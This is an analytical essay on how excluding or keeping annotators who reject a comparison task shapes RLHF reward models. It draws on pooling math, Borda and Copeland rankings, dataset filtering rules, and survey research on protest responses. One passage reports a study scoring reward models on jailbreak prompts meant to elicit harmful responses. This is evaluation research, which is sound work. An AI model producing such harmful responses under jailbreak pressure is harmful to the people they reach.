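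In the most extreme case, the model has a single feature, warmth, and the two responses in every pair differ in warmth by the same amount. Half of the comparisons are apologies like the father's, where the warm draft gets 48% of the votes because 20 annotators object. The other half are thank-you notes, where nobody objects and the warm note gets 60%. The model has only one weight for both halves, so it fits the pooled share of 54%, and the reward gap is ln(54/46), or 0.160, on every comparison.

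The reward gap between warm and plain thank-you notes has fallen from 0.405 to 0.160 because some annotators think machines should not write apologies. Votes on thank-you notes also affect the reward for apologies, so the warm apology now scores higher than the plain one, although 52% of annotators chose the plain one.

Real reward models have many more features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA. A model with that many could learn that warmth counts for more in thank-you notes than in apologies. Rejecting annotators' votes on one kind of message would then have little effect on the reward for the other.

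Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, encountered this kind of separation when they wanted to study data without it. HH-RLHF combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were designed to elicit harmful behaviour, so reward models trained on both parts could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite standard.

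They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one. They also measured how well each model rated helpfulness on harmless prompts.

| Labels used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
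| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

This may be the closest thing to an experiment on annotators who reject a standard. If half of the annotators replaced the developer's definition of a good response with their own, and nothing in the prompt showed which half had judged each example, the data would look much like the mixed set. But an AI model produced the labels, no annotator had rejected a standard, and half is a much larger share than 20 people in 100.

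Shared weights can even override a unanimous vote. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with fixed features can reverse a ranking on which every annotator agreed, and they cite later work that extends the proof to richer models. This can happen in the single-feature model. Suppose complaints to a bank make up a quarter of the comparisons, and every annotator prefers the plain complaint. On the rest of the data, 80% prefer the warmer response. The pooled share for warmth is 60%, so the warm complaint gets the higher score although nobody chose it. A developer therefore cannot infer from a score how people voted on that prompt, or whether anyone objected to it.

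### What exclusion assumes

Suppose the developer identifies all 20 annotators who object to the apology and removes their votes. A now has 48 votes out of 80, and the gap returns to 0.405. Treating this as a correction assumes something about what the 20 would have preferred.

To see the assumption, suppose the developer wants to know how all 100 would choose if all of them accepted the task. Let m be the share of the 20 who would then choose A. This is not the same as q, which describes their clicks while they reject the task. The full group's share for A would be (1 − e)p + em. Nobody has observed m, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the share could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. Exclusion reports 60%. Its error is

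$$p - \big[(1-e)\,p + e\,m\big] = e\,(p - m)$$

The error is therefore the share of people who reject the task multiplied by the difference between the two groups' preferences. It is zero if the 20 would have split 60 to 40 like everyone else. If 30% of them would have chosen A, the true share for A is 54%, and excluding them overstates it by six percentage points.

Keeping the votes also introduces an error, e(q − m), so exclusion is better when m is closer to p than to q. If the 20 clicked at random, exclusion is better when more than 55% of them would have preferred A. If they all chose B, the threshold falls to 30%. Since m is unknown, the developer has to judge whether to exclude the votes from the reasons people give for objecting.

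Collecting more votes of the same kind does not help. With 80 accepting annotators, the 95% margin of error around 60% is about 11 points. With 8,000, it is about one point. If the true share is 54%, only the first range includes it, so the larger sample makes the developer more confident in the wrong number. New annotators who accept the task provide more information about p, and those who reject it provide more about q, but neither group reveals m.

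Votes from annotators who first rejected the task but later accepted it could narrow the range. Suppose the developer repairs the task, ten of the 20 now accept it, and four of those ten choose A. The share of the full group choosing A must then be between 52% and 62%. The developer still cannot assume that the remaining ten would split the same way, because they still reject the task.

It isn't always clear what m means. The woman who thought the lentil soup comparison was a test of her would have an ordinary preference between the recipes if she believed the stated purpose. If the nurse accepted the definition of "harmless", she would choose the response that withholds the dose, but the developer already knew that the definition favours that response. For someone who believes no machine should write an apology, there may be no fact about which draft she would prefer if she believed otherwise.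 In that case, the range from 48% to 68% reflects a choice that the developer has to make and that no survey could settle.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) define developers' target as the share of users who would prefer one response to the other, and point out that developers do not have this figure. To estimate it for 150 pairs, they asked three annotators how many people out of ten would choose each response. The predictions of a popular open reward model correlated with these estimates at 0.802 when the prompt had one correct answer, but only at 0.572 when it had several.

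The researchers were studying differences in taste, and nobody had rejected the task. Their question might still be useful with people who reject it. An annotator who refuses to choose between two apologies may be willing to predict how ten other people would choose. Her answer would not reveal her own preference, but she could give it without endorsing either draft.

### Several responses and the Borda count

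The reward model has to rank all the responses the assistant could write to a prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues analyzed what happens when annotators differ in ways the model cannot see, which they call hidden context. Whether an annotator accepts the task is hidden context, since it affects her votes and the model never receives it. The researchers proved that standard preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that an annotator prefers the response to the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for each rival ranked below them.

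Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Annotators prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 90% of the time. Response a wins both of its comparisons, but its average is 60%, while b averages 65% (40% against a and 90% against c). The reward model therefore gives b the highest score. They also count each response as half preferred to itself, which changes the averages to 57% and 60% but not the order.

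The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit all three percentages at once. A 60% preference for a over b implies a gap of 0.405, and a 90% preference for b over c implies a gap of 2.197. Together they would make annotators choose a over c 93% of the time, but only 60% do. Training has to compromise. Write σ for the logistic function that turns score gaps into probabilities. At the best fit, every response i satisfies

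$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ preferred to } j)$$

The left side adds up the model's predicted win rates for the response, and the right side adds up the actual ones. If the left side were smaller, raising the response's score would improve the fit. Because a higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual average win rates. With c's score set to 0, the solution has a at 1.03 and b at 1.17. The model predicts that a beats b only 46% of the time and c 74% of the time, which average to the required 60%.

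The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that each response has its own score, so it describes real reward models only roughly. When there are only two responses, as in the 100-annotator case, the Borda count ranks them in the same order as the vote.

With three or more responses, dropping comparisons can change the order of responses that nobody objected to. Suppose c is a crude joke and many annotators refuse to compare it with anything. If the developer drops every comparison that includes c, only the comparisons between a and b remain, and a moves ahead of b. Merely changing how often a response appears can have the same effect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other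 two, even with unlimited data.

Dropping people can have the same effect. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three voting rules pick three different winners. Under the Borda rule, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Two of the voters ranked the options C, B, A. If those two had rejected the task and been excluded, B would have won with 22 points to C's 21.

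If developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, the model instead ranks responses by how many contests they win, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Under this rule, called the Copeland rule, a comes first again. In the 100-annotator case, a majority vote would remove the effect of random clicks, since 58 votes and 60 votes produce the same label, but it would also turn the plain draft's 52 votes into a win. These results depend on a large panel. With only three annotators per pair, the label favours A about 65% of the time if everyone accepts the task, 62% if a fifth click at random, and 47% if that fifth always choose B.

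The Borda count also does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which response a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response b is worth 3 to half of the annotators and −1 to the other half, so it is better than a on average. In another, b is worth 1 to one half and −3 to the other, so it is worse on average. Both populations split 50–50 between a and b, so a developer cannot distinguish them from any number of such comparisons. Similarly, a developer cannot tell from clicks whether the 20 who object to the apology care far more about it than the 80 who do not.

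*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of annotator, and that this requires rankings of at least three responses. But Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough under certain conditions. The developer then has to record which comparisons came from the same person, since anonymous data do not show this.

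Finally, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose someone who objects to machine-written apologies wants the plain draft to beat the warm one. She can vote for the plain draft when the two are compared, and she can also vote against the warm draft in every other comparison, even when she thinks the alternative is worse. Each of those other votes lowers the warm draft's average without changing the plain draft's.

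## Excluding annotators or comparisons: rules in use and their measured effects

A developer who excludes data has to decide how much to remove. Suppose the man who objected to both retirement jokes has judged 200 comparisons, each also judged by two other annotators, and objected to five of them. Removing him from the dataset deletes all 200 of his judgments, including the 195 he made without objecting. Removing only the judgments he objected to making deletes five. Removing those five comparisons altogether deletes 15 judgments, ten of them from colleagues who may have had no objection.

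Excluding the man discards his preferences on every topic. Excluding only his five judgments lets the votes of people who accepted the jokes stand in for his, which causes an error if he would have voted differently. If the five comparisons are dropped entirely, the reward model must generalize from other prompts to score such jokes.

Developers mostly wrote their rules to deal with poor work and disagreement. Any effect on people who reject the task is a side effect.

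### Removing people

For InstructGPT, OpenAI did much of its screening of contractors before they started work. Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants a test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings of responses matched the researchers' own, and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff.

Whether the nurse would pass such a test depends on how many of its questions involve her objection. Suppose she agrees with the researchers on 80% of ordinary items and on none of the items about drug doses. If doses make up 5% of the test, she scores 76% and gets the job. If they make up 10%, she scores 72% and probably does not. If she is rejected, her objection never enters the dataset, and nobody can tell from the data that she applied. She could also pass by giving the answers she thinks the researchers want, which would show that she understands their standard but not that she accepts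 it.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors to evaluate the finished models, without giving them the screening test. These contractors agreed with each other about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. High agreement therefore did not require screening, at least among contractors from those vendors.

For its 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic did not filter crowdworkers on agreement with its researchers, as Coyne points out, though it banned a few. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives Anthropic's agreement rate as 63% and describes it as agreement among annotators. In Anthropic's paper, the figure is for agreement between crowdworkers and the company's researchers, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 73%. The 2025 paper also mentions Menick and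 colleagues, who used a "super group" of annotators who had agreed closely with experts.

These rules are several years old and may not reflect what the companies do now. More recent published datasets still rely on removing annotators. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering work experience for code. They attribute the high agreement among annotators partly to filtering out those who performed badly. This filtering can catch annotators who object to the task if the developer counts departures from the guidelines as bad performance.

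Some rules leave even more room for interpretation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. The study removed 151 of 972 judgments (15.5%) for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or "other abnormal annotator behaviors". If participants found the use of their personal information intrusive, that last category might cover those who clicked the same button throughout, but probably not those who always chose the impersonal answer.

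The same researchers then excluded weak preferences. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and chose the same side 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", but only 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Citing this difference, the researchers trained and tested their reward model on only 291 clear preferences, or 30% of the original 972 judgments. The evidence is thin, since the percentages come from 46 and 29 comparisons and the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. The model's reported accuracy of 72.8% also applies only to the clear preferences.

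### Removing judgments

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset with the same seven options and the same number of annotators per pair as HelpSteer3-Preference. Preferences ran from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3, with no zero, because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of declaring a tie. The seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was scored as −100.

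HelpSteer3-Preference later used much the same procedure but deleted only the −100 scores, keeping the other judgments of the same pair. After these deletions and skipped tasks, under 10% of the pairs had fewer than three usable judgments. It dropped 10% of the pairs because their three closest scores spanned more than two points, then 22% of the rest because their average rounded to zero.

These two rules together leave about 70% of the pairs. Some of the dropped pairs had a majority preference. For example, scores of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to zero, although two of the three annotators preferred Response 1.

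These steps can treat the same objection in quite different ways. Suppose Response 1 states the dangerous dose of paracetamol and Response 2 withholds it. Nurses who reject the definition of "harmless" answer −3, and everyone else answers 2. What happens depends on how many people judge the pair:

| Annotators | One nurse | Two nurses | Three nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pair dropped | Pair dropped | Label favours the dose |
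| 4 | Label favours the refusal | Pair dropped | Label favours the dose |
| 5 | Label favours the refusal | Label favours the refusal | Label favours the dose |

A single nurse can keep the pair out of training when there are three annotators, but even two nurses have no effect on the label when there are five. The rule about spread can never remove a pair that five people have scored, because at least three of the scores must have the same sign, and scores with the same sign are never more than two points apart. Whether the developer removes an objector's judgment or the whole comparison therefore depends on the number of annotators, not on the reason for the objection.

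Majority voting also excludes judgments, since it discards the minority's votes before training. According to *Diverging Preferences*, standard reward models trained on the resulting labels fail to distinguish unanimous preferences from contested ones.

Wang and colleagues also excluded some written reasons. Annotators had to justify each choice, and 7.6% of the justifications never said which response was better. Some listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing them, and others called the responses equal, though the form had no such option. The researchers dropped these justifications from the set they used to train models on written reasons, because they wanted a standard format and did not trust a language model to rewrite them. The exclusion was sensible for that purpose, but these justifications are some of the dataset's closest evidence on premise rejection, because the annotators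 declined in writing to make a comparison that the form required. Many of these annotators may have seen no difference between the responses.

### What the neither option measures

The share of −100 ("neither") answers would not show how many annotators rejected the task, because Wang and colleagues' guidelines reserved that option for "egregious issues", such as when neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer. In their example, the question asks for the time in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco, and the two responses wrongly say 8 p.m. and 10 p.m. An annotator who chooses "neither" here is doing the task as instructed.

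The guidelines also told annotators to state a preference if both responses did what the prompt asked without a critical error. Both retirement jokes do what the prompt asked, so the man who objects to them would arguably have to pick one, as would someone who believes that no assistant should write the apology to the estranged daughter. If either chooses "neither" anyway, the developer stores −100, the same value as for responses that give the wrong time in Singapore.

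The guidelines required annotators to prefer the shorter response when they could see no other difference. The social worker chose the shorter note to the flatmate in protest, but under these guidelines that choice would look like a correct use of the tie-breaking rule.

### Why pruning raises agreement

Wang and colleagues report that agreement rose sharply as they processed the data. They measured it with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between annotators with what chance would produce:

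$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between two scores for the same pair}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the differences are squared, a six-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a two-point one.

| Data | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All scores | 0.489 |
| Closest three scores, without widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
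| The same, without pairs that average to zero | 0.878 |

The researchers correctly conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, but such a procedure would almost inevitably do so. Choosing the three closest scores and dropping pairs whose scores remain far apart both remove the largest differences, so the top of the fraction shrinks much more than the bottom. Dropping pairs that average to zero also improves agreement. These pairs have scores such as −1, −1 and 1, which have the largest average squared difference possible for three scores that span at most two points.

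A simple calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose three annotators choose each score by rolling a die with the faces −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Before any pruning, kappa is zero. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 span two points or less, and kappa among these is 0.83. Six of the 60 average to zero, and without them kappa is 0.86. Annotators who never read a word would therefore end up with almost the same agreement as those in HelpSteer2-Preference. (Some software counts −1 and 1 as neighbours, since no option lies between them. On that basis the two figures are 0.76 and 0.77, still far above zero.)

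The annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference were clearly not choosing at random. Their kappa was 0.489 before pruning, and about 70% of their pairs survived, compared with 25% in the dice example. These two figures are evidence of how well the annotators agreed, whereas the kappa after pruning mostly reflects the filter. The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference, which they calculated after similar processing.

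Real agreement would not prove that the labels are right either. If four annotators follow the definition of "harmless" and the nurse does not, dropping her score leaves perfect agreement but does not show whether withholding the dose is harmless. The developer could better check the labels by showing the surviving pairs to new annotators whose answers are not used in the pruning. If they agreed with the pruned labels more often than with labels made from all the original scores, pruning would have made the labels better at predicting what people choose. The developer would have to check the dropped pairs too, since easy pairs are the most likely to survive.

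### Removing comparisons

As Wang and colleagues describe it, their rule for HelpSteer3-Preference removes a whole comparison if even one annotator answers "neither". They say the rule follows the earlier dataset, but the earlier paper describes excluding only the −100 scores.

To see how much data such a veto can remove, let e be the share of annotators who choose "neither" and n the number who judge each comparison. If they decide independently, a comparison survives with probability

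$$(1-e)^n$$

| Share choosing "neither" | Survival with three annotators | Survival with five annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 90% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% |

Hiring more annotators usually makes a dataset more reliable, but under this rule it also removes more comparisons. With five annotators and a 30% refusal rate, 84% of comparisons would still have at least three judgments if the developer deleted only the −100 scores.

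The formula assumes that annotators are equally likely to refuse any comparison. If every annotator refused the same 30% of comparisons, 70% would remain, however many people judged each one. Real refusals probably fall between these two cases, because some prompts are more objectionable than others.

Uneven rejection rates change what the reward model learns about. Suppose a tenth of 10,000 comparisons are personal apologies, where 30% of annotators choose "neither", compared with 2% elsewhere. If each comparison has five annotators and a single "neither" removes it, about 168 of the 1,000 apologies remain, along with 8,135 of the other 9,000 comparisons. The share of apologies falls from 10% to 2%, and all the remaining judgments on them come from annotators who were willing to compare them. Users may still ask the assistant for apologies as often as before, but its reward model was trained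 on few examples and none of the objections.

A saboteur can also exploit the veto. If he expects to be outvoted, he can choose "neither", which deletes the comparison and wastes the work of two to four other people. Someone who always chooses "neither" deletes every comparison she receives. A developer could limit this by requiring two refusals, but then a single annotator with a good reason to refuse could no longer veto a comparison.

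The rule for zero averages can also exclude more comparisons from some groups of annotators than from others. Scale AI and Translated supplied the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI's annotators mostly said that one response was "better", whereas pairs judged by Translated's annotators, who handled languages other than English, most often had an average score of zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The researchers do not train on pairs that average zero, so they drop a larger share of the comparisons from Translated. An annotator who dislikes being forced to choose and always answers "slightly better" may also cause more comparisons to be dropped.

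### Dropping inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on what happens to labels when developers drop certain annotators. They used the harm ratings in PluriHarms, which run from 0 to 100. Three language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of her ratings}}$$

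A ratio near 1 means that her ratings within a theme vary as much as her ratings in general. Most annotators had lower ratios.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size and count equally, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall mean by half that gap, or 6.6 points. In their summary, the researchers mistakenly report the full 13.2 points as the shift from filtering.

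PluriHarms also reports that filtering annotators by consistency changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of its 150 prompts. For this analysis, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11.3%), and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). These add up to 18.7%, which suggests that the reported figure combines both. A developer who drops the less consistent half should probably expect the verdict to change on only about 11% of prompts. Dropping a random half would also change some verdicts, especially on prompts rated close to 50, so the effect of inconsistency itself may be even smaller.

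The ratio may also penalize careful people, because it compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme, and these prompts need not be equally harmful. Someone who rates every question about drugs at around 90 will have a low ratio, which the researchers treat as evidence of valid preferences. The nurse may have a high one if she rates questions about safe doses at 10 and questions about poisoning somebody at 90, even though she would repeat each rating exactly. Dropping her would make the labels stricter and remove a distinction that an assistant ought to learn.

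Developers could not easily screen annotators for inconsistency in advance. In a statistical model of 97 annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics, religion and several psychological traits predicted almost none of it. Differences between themes account for 51% of the variance that these traits leave unexplained, differences between annotators account for about 11%, and the rest is residual. The researchers also found no separate cluster of bad annotators. These results suggest that removing people is a poor remedy, since most of the inconsistency depends on what they are judging. It would make more sense to examine the themes where many people are inconsistent and remove or repair those items.

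None of these annotators is known to have rejected the task, and the inconsistent half probably includes people who were tired, undecided or good at telling prompts apart. The researchers did not retrain a reward model, and they call the effect of filtering on reward models an open question.

### Retraining with and without the excluded data

To measure the effect of exclusion on a reward model, a developer has to train it twice, with and without the excluded data. No published study seems to have done this for annotators who reject the task. The closest experiments exclude annotators for other reasons, or exclude comparisons regardless of who made them.

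Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the omitted contractors 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices they had trained on. Leaving out a fifth of the annotators made little difference to how well the models predicted their choices. But OpenAI had already selected many of these people for agreeing with its researchers, and the groups did not separate people by their attitude to the task. Leaving out everyone who objects to the definition of "harmless" could have a larger effect, because none of the remaining contractors would share that objection.

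In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested removing comparisons on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used human checks, language models and reward models to decide which to keep. In experiments on an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, but adding checked pairs did. Scores rose further when they took pairs they had discarded as wrong, swapped the winner and the loser, and added them back.

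They also compared three ways for people to check the data, using average scores on reward model benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs checked from the conversation and responses alone | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs checked with notes and guidelines for each item | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs checked under the full procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

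Each method used a different set of pairs, and models trained on the unchecked sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from the simplest check could be due to chance. The full procedure made a clear difference, which suggests that people are much better at finding errors when they have time, guidance and a way to look things up.

This is good evidence that removing wrong labels helps, but it doesn't show much about the effect of removing objections. Suppose one of the discarded pairs had come from the nurse. Swapping it would train the reward model to prefer the refusal, which she had not chosen. The benchmark score might still go up if the people who labeled the benchmark used the definition she rejects, because the model would then score higher when it didn't follow her choices. Liu and colleagues also tested on a benchmark of real human preferences, which reduces this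 problem, but an average across benchmarks cannot show what happened to one kind of objection.

Comparisons between datasets have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues cite results in which large reward models trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60% on a set of difficult comparisons, while similar models trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. NVIDIA's stricter rules for HelpSteer2 may have contributed, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, their annotators and the models that wrote the responses, and any of these could explain much of the difference.

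To test the effects of exclusion directly, a developer would ask annotators to judge every comparison and say whether they reject it and why. The developer would then train four reward models: one on all the judgments, one without the rejecting annotators, one without only those annotators' judgments of the comparisons they rejected, and one without those comparisons at all. Each of the last three would need a control trained with the same amount of data removed at random, since a smaller dataset can itself lower accuracy. The test set should consist of new judgments from both groups of annotators, with separate results for each, because a reward model could improve its average by predicting the larger group better and the excluded group worse.

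## What survey research found about dropping people who reject the question

Economists who use contingent valuation have argued for decades about whether to exclude people who reject a survey question. The method estimates what public goods, such as clean lakes or wild eagles, are worth to people. Researchers describe a plan to protect the good and a way of paying for it, such as a tax or a donation. They then ask respondents how much they would pay, or whether they would pay a given amount. A government can weigh the average answer against the cost of the plan.

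When a survey asks people how much tax they would pay to protect a lake, some respondents value the lake but object to the tax, distrust the agency that would spend the money, or think nobody should put a price on nature. Economists call their answers protest responses because the amounts they give, often zero, do not show what the lake is worth to them. Researchers have counted these respondents, asked for their reasons, and compared results with and without them.

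### How many people protest

In the usual reference, a 2010 review, Meyerhoff and Liebe found an average protest rate of 17.7%. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, note that the review covered 157 studies and that the highest rate was 59%.

The protest rate depends heavily on who answers. For *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems*, Puri, Levers and Pradhananga (2026) asked people in Minnesota whether they would vote for an increase of $20 to $100 a year in their property tax or rent to control species such as zebra mussels. Of 213 residents, 16.4% protested, compared with 4.3% of 844 lake association members. More than half of the protesting residents said they would oppose a property tax increase for any purpose, and 17% distrusted the government or the programme. The lake association members had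 signed up to an advocacy group's mailing list, and only 8% of the people on it replied, so the lower rate comes from an unusually committed group.

Protest rates also seem to depend on the survey's topic and design. *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys* (Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff, 2010) pooled ten surveys with 22,049 respondents. Protest rates ranged from 3.1% in a survey about bacteria in chicken fillets to 55.7% in one about protecting the Wadden Sea from rising sea levels. With other factors held constant, people were about seven percentage points less likely to protest if they would pay through a tax, and four points more likely if they had to name an amount themselves. But with only ten surveys, it is hard to separate the effect of a tax from other differences between them, including how the researchers defined a protest.

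The same question can draw more protest when it is asked again years later. Uehara, Tsuge and Ota (2018), in *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea*, compared answers given in 1998 and 2015 about three coastal projects in Japan. The share of protest answers for the first project rose from 25.7% to 41.3%. Part of the increase may come from the sample, since far more people had internet access by 2015.

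### Telling a protest from a true zero

A respondent who offers nothing may be protesting or may not care about the good, so researchers usually ask for a reason. Halstead, Luloff and Stevens (1992), in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, asked New England households whether they would give a certain amount each year to a private fund for bald eagles or other wildlife. Anyone who said no chose one of five follow-up answers:

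| Follow-up answer | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The amount is too high, but I would give a smaller one | A lower value |
| Taxes and licence fees should pay for this, not donations | A protest against the payment |
| Bald eagles are worth nothing to me | A true zero |
| Preserving them matters to me, but I refuse to put a dollar value on it | A protest on ethical grounds |
| Other | Unclear |

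Of 305 respondents, 207 offered nothing, and 98 of these chose one of the two protest answers. Only about 10% of those who offered nothing said the wildlife was worth nothing to them. Another 42% chose "other", and the researchers did not count them as protesters, so some protests probably stayed in the data.

Other studies classify people as protesters on grounds that are hard to defend. Poder, Dupras and colleagues (2016), in *The Economic Value of the Greater Montreal Blue Network (Quebec, Canada)*, excluded 124 people as protesters from a study of river and wetland restoration. Of these, 77 had said the money should go to a greater priority, such as health care. That looks more like a valuation than a protest, since they had weighed one use of the money against another. Uehara and colleagues counted opposition to a project as a protest, but some of these respondents doubted that the project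 would work, which is a good reason to pay nothing for it.

A developer who sorts annotators' written reasons would have the same problem. "This apology sounds fake" could be a criticism of one draft or an objection to any apology written by a machine.

### Protesters who still name a price

Researchers who ask for reasons only when people refuse to pay miss those who object and pay anyway, so Frey and Pirscher asked almost all of their respondents for their reasons. In a German survey, they described four improvements in farm animal welfare and asked how much more people would pay for the product. For instance, six eggs cost €1.32, and respondents said how much more they would pay if farmers raised male chicks instead of killing them.

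The researchers analysed answers from 1,335 people, most of them reached through a university mailing list. They classed 32.3% as protesters based on the reasons those people gave, but only 8.7% both protested and offered nothing for at least one of the improvements. If the researchers had asked for reasons only from people who offered nothing, they would have missed nearly three quarters of the protesters.

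Many respondents, though apparently not most, objected on moral grounds. In the smaller group, 21% of the reasons were that animal welfare is a moral question that money cannot settle, compared with 15% in the larger group. About 14% of the reasons in each group were that the government should deal with the problem. Respondents could also write their own reasons, some of which were moral. Frey and Pirscher also counted people who found the question too difficult or wanted more information, and these reasons made up 15% of the total in the larger group. These people are more like annotators who do not understand the instructions than annotators who reject them.

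The table shows the average extra payment for each improvement with and without the protesters.

| Improvement | Everyone | Without protesters who offered nothing (8.7%) | Without any protesters (32.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No killing of male chicks | €0.97 | €1.01 | €1.02 |
| More space for pigs | €2.89 | €3.09 | €3.01 |
| Pain relief for piglets | €2.61 | €2.82 | €2.78 |
| More space for chickens | €1.03 | €1.07 | €1.04 |

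Excluding protesters raised every average, but by no more than 8%. For three of the four improvements, dropping a third of the respondents changed the average less than dropping one in eleven, because most protesters offered nearly as much as everyone else. For the pigs, the larger group of protesters offered €2.67 on average, while those who offered nothing for at least one improvement averaged €0.83. Excluding unusually high offers had a much larger effect, lowering the averages by 27% to 40%.

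Frey and Pirscher's 0.4% figure does not show how many zero offers were genuine. They report it as the share of zero offers that came from people who did not care about animal welfare, and infer that hardly any zeros are genuine. But they seem to have calculated it only among people they had already classed as protesters, who would rarely give indifference as a reason.

The protesters were also a mixed group. When the researchers sorted respondents by attitudes and background, one of the two groups most inclined to protest was mostly men who often ate meat and scored low on altruism, and the other was mostly altruistic women who cared about animal rights.

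Many respondents wrote that they disliked paying for single improvements but would pay around €10 for a guarantee that covered everything. Their offers were ordinary, so the researchers could not have learned this by keeping or dropping these respondents. The man who wants a different retirement joke is in much the same position, because he cannot ask for one with either button.

Frey and Pirscher had also excluded 325 vegetarians and vegans, who do not buy the products. That makes sense in a study of prices, but it probably removed some of the strongest objections to the whole approach.

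### Arguments over exclusion

Ruiz-Frau, Gibbons and colleagues (2019), in *Preference classes in society for coastal marine protected areas*, defend excluding protesters on the ground that their answers do not fit the statistical model. They asked train passengers in Wales to choose between two plans for protecting coastal waters, each at a cost, and the current situation, at no extra cost. They excluded people who always chose the current situation and said they supported conservation but objected to paying for it. They argue that these answers are inconsistent with random utility theory, which assumes that people pick the option worth most to them, apart from random variation.

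This argument applies directly to reward models, since the Bradley-Terry model has the same form as a two-option version of the models in that study. The social worker who picks the shorter note, whatever it says, is not choosing the note she considers less harmful. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who objects to paying may attach great value to not paying, and a random utility model can represent that.

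Halstead and colleagues attribute to McGuirk, Stephenson and Taylor an argument for keeping protest responses. It holds that respondents are judging a whole policy, including how the government funds it, so refusing to pay is a legitimate answer. Halstead and colleagues accept this for surveys about a policy, but not for surveys meant to measure the value of the good itself. A person who refuses to donate to an eagle fund has clearly rejected the fund but revealed little about how much they value eagles.

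They also argue that nobody can know in advance whether excluding protesters will bias the estimate up or down. Some people protest because they care so much about wildlife that putting a price on it offends them, while others care less than average. Their survey contains signs of both. In the previous year, protesters had given an average of $11.61 to wildlife management, compared with $34.00 for everyone else. But those who protested on ethical grounds had given $27.58, and those who objected to the form of payment only $5.23. When asked how they would spend an imaginary gift of $1,000, however, the ethical protesters gave wildlife an average of $24, and those who objected to the form of payment gave $43. The ethical group had only about 36 people, so these averages are rough.

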